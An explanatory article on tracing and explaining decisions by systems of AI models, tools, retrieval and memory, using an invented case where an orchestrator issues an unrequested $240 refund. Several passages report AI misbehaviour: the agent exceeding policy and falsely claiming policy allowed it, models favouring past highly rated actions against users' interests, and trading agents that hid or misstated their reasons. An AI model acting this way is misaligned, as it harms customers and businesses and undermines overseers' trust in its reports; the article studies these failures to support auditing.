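# How to explain a decision made by a system of AI models, tools and retrieval

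## What a scaffolded system is and what explaining its decision means

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies rarely use one on its own. Engineers surround it with ordinary code that feeds it instructions and documents, carries out the actions it requests and, in many products, passes its output to other models. The resulting system can look up an order, decide what to do about it and move money without a person taking part. When it makes a bad or surprising decision, someone will want to know why. The reason is harder to find than it would be for a single model, because it may lie in any of the parts, or in something that one part failed to pass to another.

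Explainable AI developed around single models with one input and one output, such as a program that scores a loan application. Explaining a decision by a system of models, tools and stored text is a newer problem, and is easiest to understand through an example.

### The refund case

Suppose a customer writes to an online retailer to ask where a $240 order is. The retailer's customer-service system handles the message in seven steps:

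1. The orchestrator, the model in charge of the conversation, reads the question together with a memory note: customers rated past refunds highly.
2. It asks a second model, the policy subagent, for the refund rules.
3. The subagent retrieves two documents: the current policy, which allows a refund after 14 days' delay, and a superseded one, which allowed it after 7.
4. The subagent returns only "refunds are allowed after 7 days".
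5. The orchestrator looks up the order and finds that it is 9 days late.
6. It issues the refund.
7. It tells the customer that policy allows it.

The refund was wrong. The order was 5 days short of the current threshold, and the customer had not asked for a refund anyway. (Nor does the customer ever find out where the order is.)

This invented case adapts an example from *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which an agent receives a query about a delayed shipment and issues a refund, driven by a memory of earlier refunds that had scored well. The second model and the two policies are additions to that example. According to AWS's *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025), an agent in that real customer-service product can look up an order's status and process a refund with no human involved. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict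 Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) covers further additions to the product.

### The parts of the system

The orchestrator and the subagent are both language models. A model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so any information it should use about a particular customer has to be in its context, which is all the text it receives before it produces its next output. At step 1 the orchestrator's context contains the retailer's instructions, the customer's question and the memory note. The text of the 14-day policy reached the subagent's context but is not in the orchestrator's context at any step.

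The scaffold is the ordinary code around the models. It builds their contexts, runs the actions they request and passes messages between them. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) reserves "scaffolding" for what the model works from (instructions, tool descriptions, output format) and uses "harness" for the code that runs the loop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. The choice of word hardly matters for the refund case, but the code needs a name because people who talk about "the model's decision" easily forget it. In that case, the scaffold put the memory note into the orchestrator's context at step 1.

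Models act through tool calls. A model writes structured text that names a function and the values to pass to it, the scaffold runs the function, and the result goes back into the context. Step 5 calls the order database, and step 6 calls the payment system. The orchestrator can issue a refund only through the second call, so a check in the code that rejects refunds on orders less than 14 days late would have blocked the payment whatever the models had written.

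Retrieval searches stored documents and places the results in a model's context. In step 3, the search found the right policy but also a wrong one. Memory works similarly but draws on text the system saved from earlier runs. Hugging Face distinguishes short-term memory, which is what remains in the context during a run, from long-term memory, which is kept in outside storage until the system fetches it. The note about highly rated refunds is long-term memory, so the system's dealings with other customers can affect what happens to this one through that note.

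An orchestrator splits a task, delegates the parts and combines the results. It can be ordinary code, but in the refund case it is a model. A subagent is a model that receives one of the parts, usually with its own context, and returns a result. The caller does not need to know how the subagent arrived at that result. This is convenient for engineers because it keeps each context short, but in the refund case it also meant that a six-word sentence replaced two policy documents.

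A component is any part of the system that can affect a decision, such as a model in a given role, a tool, a retriever, a memory store, or the scaffold's code. If one model fills both roles in the refund case, it still counts as two components because it works from different text in each.

### Writing a run down

A run is one execution of the system from request to outcome, and a trace is the stored record of a run. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write a run as a sequence:

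τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, sₙ)

Here sₜ is the state before action number t, aₜ is the action, and oₜ is the observation that comes back. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, count working memory and retrieved text as part of the state, and they add the rule that leads from one state to the next:

aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ),  sₜ₊₁ = Update(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

The first half means that the system draws its action from a set of probabilities that depend on the state, so the same state can lead to different actions on different occasions. (The usual name for π is a "policy", which has nothing to do with refund policies.) The second half means that the state then takes in the action and whatever came of it. From the orchestrator's side, four actions cover the refund case:

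| t | State sₜ | Action aₜ | Observation oₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Customer's question, memory note (step 1) | Ask the subagent for the refund rules (step 2) | "Refunds are allowed after 7 days" (step 4) |
| 1 | The same, plus the 7-day sentence | Look up the order (step 5) | 9 days late (step 5) |
| 2 | The same, plus the delay | Refund $240 (step 6) | The refund goes through |
| 3 | The same, plus the completed refund | Tell the customer that policy allows it (step 7) | None |

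Step 3 is missing from the table because it belongs to a second sequence, the subagent's, which began with the orchestrator's request, continued through the search and ended with the 7-day sentence. In the orchestrator's sequence, all of that appears only as the single observation o₀. An investigator who had only the orchestrator's half of the trace would see a system that looked up the rule, checked the order against it and complied.

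Qian and colleagues use a slightly different notation, in which each action depends on the history, Hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), where o₀ is now the initial input. Retrieved documents and memories count as observations, and a model's written reasoning counts as an action, as do its tool calls. The history and the state are the same when the model's context contains everything so far. They differ once the scaffold shortens or summarises the context, because the full history then includes text that is no longer in the model's context.

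### Explaining a prediction and explaining a run

A single prediction is much simpler: y = f(x), with one input, one fixed model and one output. The common way to explain it is to score each feature of x by how much it raised or lowered the output. LIME and SHAP, two well-known methods of this kind, treat the model as a black box and use only its inputs and outputs (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026, *Interpreting Agentic Systems*). Chaduvula and colleagues tried them on classifiers that sort job advertisements into IT and non-IT posts, where the features are words. When they perturbed the data, the ranking of the words stayed fairly stable for a simple linear model (a rank correlation of 0.86) and was less stable for a small neural network (0.61).

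An investigator could do the same at step 6, scoring each piece of the orchestrator's context by its effect on the decision to refund. The scores might well be informative about the memory note, the 7-day sentence and the 9 days, but they could not cover the 14-day rule, because the error was that this rule was missing from the context. A run also produces many of its own inputs. The orchestrator had the 7-day sentence at step 6 because of what it had asked at step 2 and what the subagent left out at step 4. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) therefore looks for causes across the whole run, among user messages, tool interactions, retrieved text, memory and system instructions. An explanation now has to cover τ instead of only y, and explaining any one action in τ means showing why the system took it at that point rather than an alternative. At step 6 the obvious alternative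 was to answer the customer's question.

Chaduvula and colleagues also tried to show the difference by experiment. They had a language model label the traces of 50 runs on an airline customer-service benchmark for faults. One fault, losing track of the state of the task, appeared in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. They then fitted a small statistical model that predicts success from the labels, and applied SHAP to it. This produced a sensible ranking of faults across all the runs but did not show where any particular run had gone wrong.

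This evidence is weaker than it looks because the SHAP scores explained the small statistical model, not the agent's choice of any action. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well input scoring explains a single step. The paper's percentages also imply 19 failed runs, but it counts 22 elsewhere. Neither problem affects the point about the missing 14-day rule. That point raises the possibility of explaining the subagent separately and joining the two accounts, but whether explanations of the components can add up to an explanation of the system is disputed.

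### Four meanings of "why"

Someone who asks why the system refunded the order could be asking what happened, what influenced the decision, what justified it, or who is responsible for it. People often treat these as one question, but in the refund case each has a different answer.

The record of what happened consists of seven steps, including the retrieval of a 14-day policy that does not appear in later steps. But a system's messages are poor evidence of what it did. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Similarly, the payment records are the proof that $240 left the retailer's account.

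The record does not show what influenced the decision. The memory note and the 7-day sentence were both in the context at step 6, but text can be in the context without affecting the decision. Something influenced the decision only if the decision would have been different, or at least less likely, without it. The note is a likely influence, because a rule that permits refunds is no reason to give one to a customer who only wants to know where a parcel is, so something else probably led the orchestrator to pay.

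Some experiments support that suspicion. For *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 test cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a set of remembered actions and the feedback they had received, and gave them to seven language models. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time did what had scored well before, against the interests of the user or the business. Without the memories, none of the models did so. In a separate simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, a model's behaviour was stable until it collapsed at round 60, shortly after the model had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. *MemEvoBench* (2026) lists a similar failure, in which an agent remembers refunds for lost parcels and extends them to customers who had signed for theirs. The 60% figure is weak evidence about the refund case, because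 the researchers designed the memories to tempt the models, and those models are now more than a year old. The comparison with and without memories is better evidence. It suggests that the note and the 7-day sentence probably both contributed, the note by making a refund attractive and the sentence by removing the obstacle to it, but this hypothesis is untested.

Nothing justified the refund. Justification depends on the policy in force, which required 14 days. The superseded policy can be a cause of the decision without justifying it. A system can also reach an acceptable decision for a bad reason. If the order had been 15 days late, the same run with the same memory note would have ended in a refund that policy allowed, and nobody would have looked for a fault. Qian and colleagues criticize research that studies only failed runs for overlooking such cases.

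The message at step 7 mixes the two questions. Its justification is false, but it could still be a faithful explanation, one that reports what actually influenced the decision. If the 7-day sentence was decisive, the message is partly faithful even though it is wrong about the policy. If the memory note was the main influence, the message leaves it out.

Responsibility for the refund lies with people and firms. The retailer answers to the customer, and PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts are holding businesses to what their chatbots say. Inside the retailer, somebody left an outdated policy where the search could find it, somebody chose to store customer ratings as memory, and somebody let the system pay out $240 without a check. None of these people appears in the seven steps. The subagent does appear, and its sentence at step 4 introduced the wrong rule into the orchestrator's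 context, but a subagent cannot repay anyone or change how the company works.

### Who asks which question

A developer mostly wants to know what influenced the decision, because that is what a repair has to change. Deleting the old policy will not help much if the memory note would have produced a refund anyway. An auditor first asks what happened and whether the rules justified it, and needs evidence that a third party can check and the name of whoever was responsible for the failed control. Raza and colleagues make a similar distinction: developers need debugging traces, while auditors need reproducible traces that link outcomes to decisions. They add regulators, who need documentation and incident records.

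Raza and colleagues list three questions for the person affected by a decision: why did I get this result, how did the agent arrive at it, and what does it mean for me? They ran no user study to support the list, but the third question fits the refund case well. The customer has $240 and no parcel, and will want to know whether the parcel is still coming and whether the retailer can take the money back. If the retailer tries to, the customer will be more interested in what justified the refund and who is responsible for the mistake. In some places, the law gives people in that position a right to an explanation. Another customer whose order is also 9 days late, and who is correctly refused a refund, could fairly ask why somebody else was paid.

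## Recording a run so that it can be explained later

An investigator can only work with what the retailer's system recorded during the run. Running the system again may produce different text, so any text that wasn't saved is usually lost. Most teams record runs with distributed tracing, a technique engineers already used to follow a web request through many servers.

### Spans, parents and identifiers

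A span is the record of one operation. It has a name, a start time, an end time and a list of attributes, which are named fields such as the model used or the number of tokens it read (tokens are the word fragments that models process). It also carries identifiers. Every span in a run shares one trace identifier, and each span has an identifier of its own. A span also stores the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it. From these, software can rebuild the run as a tree. For the refund case it might look like this:

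```
invoke_agent orchestrator
├── chat                           asks for the refund rules (steps 1-2)
├── invoke_agent policy-subagent
│   ├── chat                       decides what to search for
│   ├── retrieval policy-library   finds two policies (step 3)
│   └── chat                       writes the 7-day sentence (step 4)
├── chat                           asks for the order's status
├── execute_tool look_up_order     9 days late (step 5)
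├── chat                           decides to refund
├── execute_tool issue_refund      pays $240 (step 6)
└── chat                           writes to the customer (step 7)
```

The tree has more lines than the case has steps because each model call gets its own span. It also shows the subagent's sequence within the orchestrator's, where the notation of states and actions showed only a single observation.

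If the subagent runs in the same program as the orchestrator, the tracing library tracks which span is open and makes it the parent of the next one. If the subagent or a tool runs on another machine, the caller has to send the trace identifier and its own span identifier with the request, usually in a header defined by the W3C Trace Context standard. The receiving machine copies the trace identifier onto its own spans and records the caller's span as their parent.

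Both the caller and the component it calls have to use the shared identifier. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* describes what happens without it when an agent calls a tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. The agent and the tool's server produce separate traces, and nothing connects them. If an outside vendor ran the policy subagent and ignored the identifier, the retailer would have only the orchestrator's part of the run.

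### The OpenTelemetry conventions

Anyone recording a trace also has to choose names for its spans and fields. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes shared formats for traces, has been developing a vocabulary for generative AI since April 2024. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines spans for model calls, retrieval and tool calls. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds separate spans for creating and invoking an agent, with optional fields for the agent's version, the conversation and the data source.

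A later version from OpenTelemetry also has a workflow span, for a process that coordinates several agents. Libraries should report it only if they can reliably tell a workflow from an agent. CrewAI should report workflow spans because it has a separate concept for a team of agents. Google's ADK should not, because it treats the coordinator as another agent. The same run can therefore produce differently shaped trees in different frameworks.

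In late 2026 the conventions still had the official status "Development", which means that names and structures can change. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that the project moved them into their own repository in June so that they could develop at their own pace. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found no official release there as of August 21, and Datadog's monthly headlines up to October announce none. A speaker at Observability Summit North America (2026) described adoption as uneven. Older libraries keep the old field names unless a developer switches them over, so the record of one run can contain both old and new names.

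Here is the retrieval span for step 3, with invented identifiers and scores:

```
name                          retrieval policy-library
trace id                      run-5521
span id                       span-04
parent id                     span-02   (the policy subagent)
gen_ai.operation.name         retrieval
gen_ai.data_source.id         policy-library
gen_ai.retrieval.query.text   refund rules for late orders
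gen_ai.retrieval.documents    [ {id: doc_41, score: 0.93},
                                {id: doc_87, score: 0.90} ]
```

Document 41 is the superseded 7-day policy and document 87 is the current 14-day one, but the span doesn't show this. OpenTelemetry specifies at least an identifier and a relevance score for each document. The score measures how well a text matches the search, and an outdated policy can match perfectly. The retailer could add a field for validity status, which would record whether the document was in force at the time of the search. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) similarly propose that when a system merges old memories, the record should state which entries are still valid and which have been superseded.

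Without that field, the investigator has to open both documents. By then somebody may have deleted the old policy, since that is the obvious fix, and its identifier would no longer match any document. So the retailer needs to keep a copy of every version its system has retrieved.

### What the default leaves out

Most deployments would not record even as much detail as the span above, because the query and the list of documents are both optional fields. OpenTelemetry tells libraries to leave out instructions, messages and model outputs unless a developer switches them on, because this text is often large and sensitive. Developers can keep the default, put the text on the spans, or store it elsewhere and put a reference on the spans. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems that handle sensitive or high-volume data, but its text still has only a to-do note for a common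 reference format.

In the refund case, the default trace would contain the tree, the times, the model names and the token counts. An engineer could see that the subagent searched the policy library and that the refund tool ran without an error. The trace would omit the customer's question, the memory note, the 7-day sentence and the 9 days. It would also omit the $240, because tool arguments and results are also optional. An engineer could use this trace to find a slow step or a crashed tool, but the refund had no slow steps, every operation succeeded, and the fault was in text that the trace omits.

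### Where to capture the run

Framework hooks are pieces of code that run before and after each operation in the scaffold. They capture the structure of a run best, because the framework tracks which subagent it is calling and why a document is in the context. Some products have this recording built in. For example, the coding agent Claude Code can emit OpenTelemetry data itself, according to the monitoring company Honeycomb. Hooks miss whatever bypasses the framework. According to OpenTelemetry, application code often runs tools directly, and developers should add spans for those tool calls by hand.

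A proxy is a relay between the system and the model provider's interface. It records the exact text that each model received and returned, whatever framework produced it, including anything the scaffold added just before the call. But it records only model traffic, so at step 6 it would record the orchestrator's request for a refund and later the tool's reply, which the scaffold pastes into the next context, but not the payment itself. It also cannot distinguish the orchestrator's calls from the subagent's unless the scaffold labels them.

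A third place to record is the operating system, below the scaffold. Monitoring there covers the programs that ran, the files they opened and the machines they contacted, and a developer cannot accidentally leave a tool out. But these events are hard to interpret. A connection to the payment provider could be a refund, a charge or a status check. The monitor cannot read encrypted text unless it captures the text inside the program before encryption, and it cannot observe a subagent on a vendor's machine. The retailer would do best to record the structure with hooks and the text with a proxy, and to use operating-system monitoring to check for activity that neither recorded.

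Shah and Kathrotia tested how much the choice of record matters. They built a wrapper that writes a record every time the scaffold moves information, for example into a context, into memory or to a subagent. They then ran 240 multi-step runs, 120 of them with planted faults. OpenTelemetry-style spans exposed 28 of the 120 faults and raised false alarms on 42 of the 120 clean runs. A log of tool calls alone exposed 20 faults and the wrapper's records exposed 118, both without false alarms. The planted faults all involve the kinds of transfer that the wrapper was built to record, so 118 is a best case. The comparison is still good evidence that ordinary traces have gaps where these transfers happen. Those gaps also make it much harder to find the step at fault.

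### What gets lost anyway

Even a team that turns on every recording option will not capture everything. A model's full reasoning is often missing, because several providers return only a summary of it or nothing at all. Greptime notes that version 1.41 of the conventions added a count of reasoning tokens. A trace could therefore show that the orchestrator reasoned at length before it issued the refund, but include none of that reasoning.

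Long runs lose text through compaction, in which the scaffold replaces older parts of the context with a summary. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark on which compaction kept, on average, only 17% of the constraints that users had set. An investigator needs the summary, because the model worked from it, and also the original text, to see what the summary left out. Replacing old tool results with placeholders is safer, because the scaffold can restore the originals later. On a coding benchmark, agents that used placeholders solved as many problems as agents that used summaries, at lower cost.

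Memory has the same problem over a longer period. Shah and Kathrotia also describe tests in which systems merged stored memories and kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. The note in the refund case, "Customers rated past refunds highly", could easily have begun as a remark about refunds that were due.

Some scaffolds keep a subagent's final answer and discard the rest of its work. In the refund case, the record would then contain the 7-day sentence but not the search. The investigator couldn't tell whether the subagent never found the 14-day policy or found it and left it out. The retailer would have to fix the search in the first case and the subagent's instructions in the second.

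A vendor can also update a hosted model without notice, so the version a firm tested may no longer be the one running. The conventions have separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, and the second often includes a date. These fields reveal an update only if the vendor changes the model's name when it changes the model. Similarly, the field for the agent's version is reliable only if developers update it whenever they edit the instructions.

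Tracing systems commonly store only a sample of runs and erase them after a while, so the record may be gone by the time someone complains. Memory makes it harder to choose how long to keep runs, because a note can remain in memory after the runs it came from have been erased. Shah and Kathrotia's rule is to keep any text that contributed to a stored memory for as long as the memory exists. Under this rule, the retailer would have to keep the old conversations and ratings behind the note until it deletes the note.

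Even a complete record of the text can omit some of what the model worked from, because servers that run models cache intermediate results to save time. In one test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a system abandoned a line of work and removed it from the context, but traces of it remained in the server's cache. These traces changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the removed text appeared nowhere in the request. Shah and Kathrotia expect this mainly on servers that keep a session open across calls.

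### Ten signals a reviewer needs

A retailer that cannot keep everything has to decide which records matter most. People in finance have thought about this longer than those in most fields, because a trading firm must be able to account for its orders. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on language-model trading agents and lists ten signals that a reviewer needs. The table applies each signal to the refund, in the paper's order, from the one that studies record most often to the one they record least often.

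| Signal | In the refund case |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and confidence | What the orchestrator wrote before it issued the refund |
| Time-stamped inputs | Both policies, with their dates, and the order's status |
| Model version and configuration | The models and instructions behind both roles |
| Messages between agents | The request at step 2 and the 7-day sentence at step 4 |
| Evaluation over time | How many earlier refunds turned out to be correct |
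| State and memory | When the system saved the memory note, and which runs read it |
| Order linked to intent | The $240 payment, tied to its reason and to the permission for it |
| Human intervention | None: nobody approved the payment |
| External records | The payment provider's own entry for the $240 |
| Identical-input replay | Whether the same context leads to a refund again |

An agent's stated reasoning is the most common signal, but Ren and colleagues trust it least. They treat it as a claim to test, because agents in several of the studies hid or misstated why they had traded. The last four rows list the records that connect a decision to its consequences, each of which appears in only a few studies.

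No study records all ten items. Ren and colleagues found that none records even the five they ask for: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, model version and configuration, the link from order to intent, and human intervention. The closest studies record three. One of these, a contest called Alpha Arena in which models traded real money, recorded inputs, reasoning and order links, but not model version and configuration or human intervention.

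This finding is about published research, and trading firms may keep better records than academics do. Many of the studies also had no reason to record an approval because nobody was there to give one. Ren and colleagues call their coding provisional because they could read only summaries of some studies. They are also inconsistent about the five items, since their introduction lists retrieved context, tool calls and output in place of reasoning, model version and the link to intent. The introduction's version would suit the refund case better because the 14-day policy was in the retrieved context.

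### Making tampering detectable

The people who keep a trace may have reasons to change it. A retailer in a dispute with a customer might prefer a record in which the subagent returned the right rule. A hash chain makes such an edit detectable. A hash function H turns any text into a short code, and changing even one character produces a different code. Each record rᵢ gets a code that also covers the code before it:

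hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

The symbol ‖ means the two pieces are joined end to end. If somebody changes "7 days" to "14 days" in the fourth record, the stored h₄ no longer matches that record. Replacing h₄ breaks h₅, and so on to the end of the chain. Deleting or reordering records also breaks the chain.

Someone with full control of the storage could recompute every code from the edit onwards, or cut off the end of the log. Depositing the latest code somewhere that person cannot reach guards against both. Shah and Kathrotia's Agent Flight Recorder condenses each batch of records into a single code and can publish these codes on a public ledger. In tests on artificial workloads it detected edits, deletions, reordering and competing versions of the log. It added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, which is trivial next to a model call.

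A signed receipt adds a record made by a second party. When the payment provider carries out the refund, it returns a statement of the amount, the time and the request it received, signed with a private key that only the provider holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The retailer cannot alter the receipt without invalidating the signature, and an agent cannot forge a receipt for a refund that never happened. Ren and colleagues mention receipts signed by the receiver as one way to get evidence strong enough for independent review.

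Neither device makes a record true. A perfect chain would preserve a false statement, such as "refunds are allowed after 7 days", without correcting it. A chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. Shah and Kathrotia assume that the scaffold is honest and that its operator cannot rewrite the storage, and they concede that actions through unlogged channels remain an open problem. Labels of origin can also be unreliable. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, one planted line of text defeated a simple check of where information came from on most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The fix was for the scaffold to match each result to the call that produced it and ignore any claim in the text about its source.

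### The privacy cost of keeping everything

The full trace of the refund contains the customer's messages and their order and payment details. The memory note leads back to conversations with other customers. OpenTelemetry warns that recorded messages are likely to include personal data. Every engineer with access to the traces can read text stored on the spans, which is a good reason to store it separately under stricter access rules.

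Hashing protects personal data less well than it seems to. A retailer's order numbers follow a pattern, so anyone could hash all the possible numbers and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend using keyed hashes for fixed identifiers, because nobody can compute them without a secret key. For text that a reviewer will need to read, they recommend encrypted or access-controlled storage. If the chain contains only the hash of a message, the retailer can also erase the message and leave the chain intact, although nobody can recover the words afterwards.

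Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that one trace rarely serves everyone, because a full record can expose sensitive data and a summary can omit the evidence needed to challenge a decision. They suggest giving different readers separate views of the same action. Such views seem to be rare. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents that they examined, 37 clearly described traces, but only one clearly described a way for affected people to challenge an action. They also cite earlier research showing that record-keeping can raise fears of surveillance at work. For example, a log that helps an investigator find out who left the old policy in the library can make that employee uncomfortable.

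Much of the information that would explain the refund is not personal. The retailer could keep the two policies, their dates, the instructions and the model versions for years with almost no risk to privacy. Deciding whether to keep the conversations behind the memory note is harder, because the retailer would have to keep them for as long as it uses the note, even though the customers in them have no connection to this order.

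## Linking the records into a graph of what came from what

A trace records what each component did and when, but the reader has to work out how the items in it are connected. In the refund case, the span for the subagent's last model call would contain two policies and the 7-day sentence, and an investigator would have to read all three to see which policy the sentence came from. A provenance graph stores the items and operations of a run as nodes, with edges that record which items each operation read or produced and which items support or contradict one another. Software can follow the edges backwards from a bad decision to its sources, or forwards from a bad source to everything that used it, directly or indirectly.

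### The W3C model

Most work on provenance starts from PROV, a general model that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) adopted as a standard years before language models were in common use. *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three types of node. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as one version of a document. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or generates entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. A PROV agent can be a person, a company or a program, so the term is broader than "AI agent".

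Seven relations connect these nodes. Usage and generation connect activities to entities, and derivation connects an entity to an earlier one that shaped it. Communication connects two activities when one uses something that the other generated. The other three relations concern responsibility. Attribution connects an entity to an agent, association connects an activity to an agent, and delegation connects an agent to the agent it acts for. An agent that delegates work keeps some of the responsibility for it.

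W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the example of a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. She can use the provenance record to trace the chart to the regional totals behind it and then to a government dataset. The record also identifies the man who drew the chart and the company he worked for. Arrows in PROV diagrams point from later items to earlier ones, so she can follow them from the chart back to its sources.

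An activity can use one thing and generate another without the second deriving from the first. If a painter mixes a colour but never applies it to the canvas, the activity used that paint and produced a painting, but the painting does not derive from the paint. W3C does not specify how to establish that one thing influenced another. In the refund case, the 14-day policy is like the unused paint, because the subagent read it and then wrote a sentence that contains nothing from it.

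### Adding prompts, model calls and tools

PROV has no specific node types for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. A model call becomes an activity that uses a prompt and a model and generates a response. A tool execution is another activity, and a communication edge connects it to the model calls that informed it. The AI agent becomes a type of PROV agent, and the graph attributes the responses to it. Developers collect this information by marking each tool function and wrapping the model in recording code. The software then joins these records to the provenance of ordinary tasks and data.

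The intended use is on a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where a language model chooses how to print each layer and its earlier choices inform later ones. A user can query the records to trace a bad choice back to the prompt, simulation scores and sensor data, and forward through the later layers. In a preliminary evaluation, Souza and colleagues ran example queries on an imitation of the planned workflow, but did not measure how often such queries lead to the real cause of an error.

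Here is the refund case in the same form. To keep the table short, each tool call shares a row with the model call that requested it.

| Step | Activity | Uses | Generates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Orchestrator asks for the rules | Question, memory note | Request to the subagent |
| 3 | Subagent searches | Request | Copies of the 7-day and 14-day policies |
| 4 | Subagent answers | Request, both policies | 7-day sentence |
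| 5 | Orchestrator looks up the order | Question, note, 7-day sentence | Order status: 9 days late |
| 6 | Orchestrator issues the refund | Question, note, 7-day sentence, order status | $240 payment |
| 7 | Orchestrator writes to the customer | All of the above in its context, and the payment result | Message that policy allows the refund |

PROV-AGENT would treat the whole prompt at step 6 as one node. The table splits the prompt into its parts, which is possible because the scaffold assembled it. Without this split, the graph could connect the refund to the prompt but not to the memory note inside it.

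### Nine relations

The table shows what each step read, but not what influenced it or what justified it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, survey 71 works on tracing agents and propose a graph that keeps these apart. Its nodes are mainly evidence units, which have content that a reader can compare with other content, and execution units, which have an actor and a time interval. A log entry for a tool call therefore becomes two nodes, the call and its output. Nine relations connect the nodes:

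| Relation | When it holds | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The scaffold supplied an item to a step | Step 6 used the memory note |
| Generate | A step produced an item | The subagent's last call generated the 7-day sentence |
| Update | A new item replaced an old one in the same storage slot | None: the two policies are separate documents |
| Derive | One item's content is a transformation of another's | The 7-day sentence derives from the old policy |
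| Depend-on | Without some item or earlier step, a step would have behaved differently | The amount paid depends on the order's price |
| Trigger | Some item or earlier step caused a step to happen at all | Possibly the memory note and the refund |
| Support | An item, taken as given, warrants a claim or an action's precondition | The old policy supports the 7-day sentence |
| Contradict | Two items cannot both be true of the same time | The current policy and the 7-day sentence |
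| Invalidate | Later evidence of sufficient authority makes a claim, memory or step unusable | An audit of past refunds could invalidate the note |

The relations need different kinds of evidence. Use and Generate come from the log. Derive, Support and Contradict require comparing the contents of two items. Depend-on and Trigger usually require an experiment, such as removing an item and running the step again. The graph has no relation for one step merely following another, because timestamps already give the order and a step does not always depend on the one before it.

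The distinction between Trigger and Support matters most for the refund. Wang and colleagues note that a false memory can cause an action without supporting anything. If an experiment showed that the orchestrator would not have paid without the memory note, the graph would gain a Trigger edge from the note to the refund, but still no Support edge, because whether earlier customers liked their refunds doesn't affect whether this order qualifies for one.

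The note lacks support because it is irrelevant, whether or not it is false. Support takes the source as given, so the old policy supports the 7-day sentence even though it is no longer in force. In the survey's worked example, a memory supports a claim until new evidence discredits it. An investigator who follows Support edges can therefore reach an obsolete document and still has to check whether it was valid at the time.

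### The view that keeps only evidence

Wang and colleagues also define a smaller graph for people who only want to know whether the evidence justified a claim or an action. It keeps the Support, Contradict, Invalidate and Derive edges and drops the other five relations. It adds a "support candidate" wherever an item's content could have reached a claim through the run's steps but nobody has yet judged whether the item supports the claim. In the worked example, the smaller graph keeps 7 of the full graph's 20 edges and adds 4 candidates.

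For the refund, this view would keep the edges between the old policy and the 7-day sentence, as well as the contradiction with the current policy. An auditor could see from these that the refund had no valid basis. A developer would need the full graph, because the view drops any Trigger edge from the memory note to the refund. Runs that unfolded quite differently can produce the same evidence view, so nobody can reconstruct a run from it.

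A candidate means only that content could have passed from one item to the other. For example, the 14-day policy would become a support candidate for the 7-day sentence even though it contradicts that sentence. The subagent read the policy before writing the sentence, and a Contradict edge does not rule a candidate out.

### Observed, inferred and declared links

Wang and colleagues label each edge with how it came to exist. The recording software observes every Use and Generate edge directly. It can also observe a Trigger edge when the scaffold itself starts a step in response to an event, such as a retry after an error. A person or a model infers other edges afterwards, including every Depend-on edge and any Support edge the system did not declare. A citation is a declared Support edge, as is the orchestrator's statement at step 7 that policy allows the refund. Declared edges are the weakest,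 because a system can cite a document that does not support its claim or that it did not use.

The labels make some errors easy to find. If the system labels one item as supporting another and a reviewer who reads both disagrees, the citation is wrong. The labels also let a reviewer list omitted items, which were available during the run but support no claim in the final answer. For the message at step 7, the list would include the 14-day policy and any irrelevant documents the search returned, so the reviewer would still need to check whether each omission was an error.

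Some links are easy to recover automatically. *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (2026) connects a tool's result to a later call that contains the same identifier, so a shared order number could connect the lookup at step 5 to the payment. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) does the same for web addresses, file names and similar strings, but only if the string occurred in exactly one tool output. It describes these links as evidence that a value was reused, not that one step depended on another. Neither method would connect the 7-day sentence to the old policy, because the sentence contains no identifier.

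More detailed logging, even of every token, would not produce Depend-on or Support edges. Wang and colleagues advise teams to record at the level of steps and to spend the rest of their budget on making runs replayable and on clear rules for judging support.

### When everything leads to everything

Suppose an investigator queries the graph for everything behind the $240 payment. The Use edges at step 6 lead to the question, the memory note, the 7-day sentence and the order status. The 7-day sentence leads to the subagent's request and both policies. The query returns every item that came before the payment in the run, which the investigator could have got by sorting the trace by time.

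A model call reads its whole context, and the log does not show which parts affected the output, so a graph that includes every possible influence must connect every output to every input. If each of n items has an edge to all the earlier ones, the graph has n(n − 1)/2 edges but contains no more information than the order of the items.

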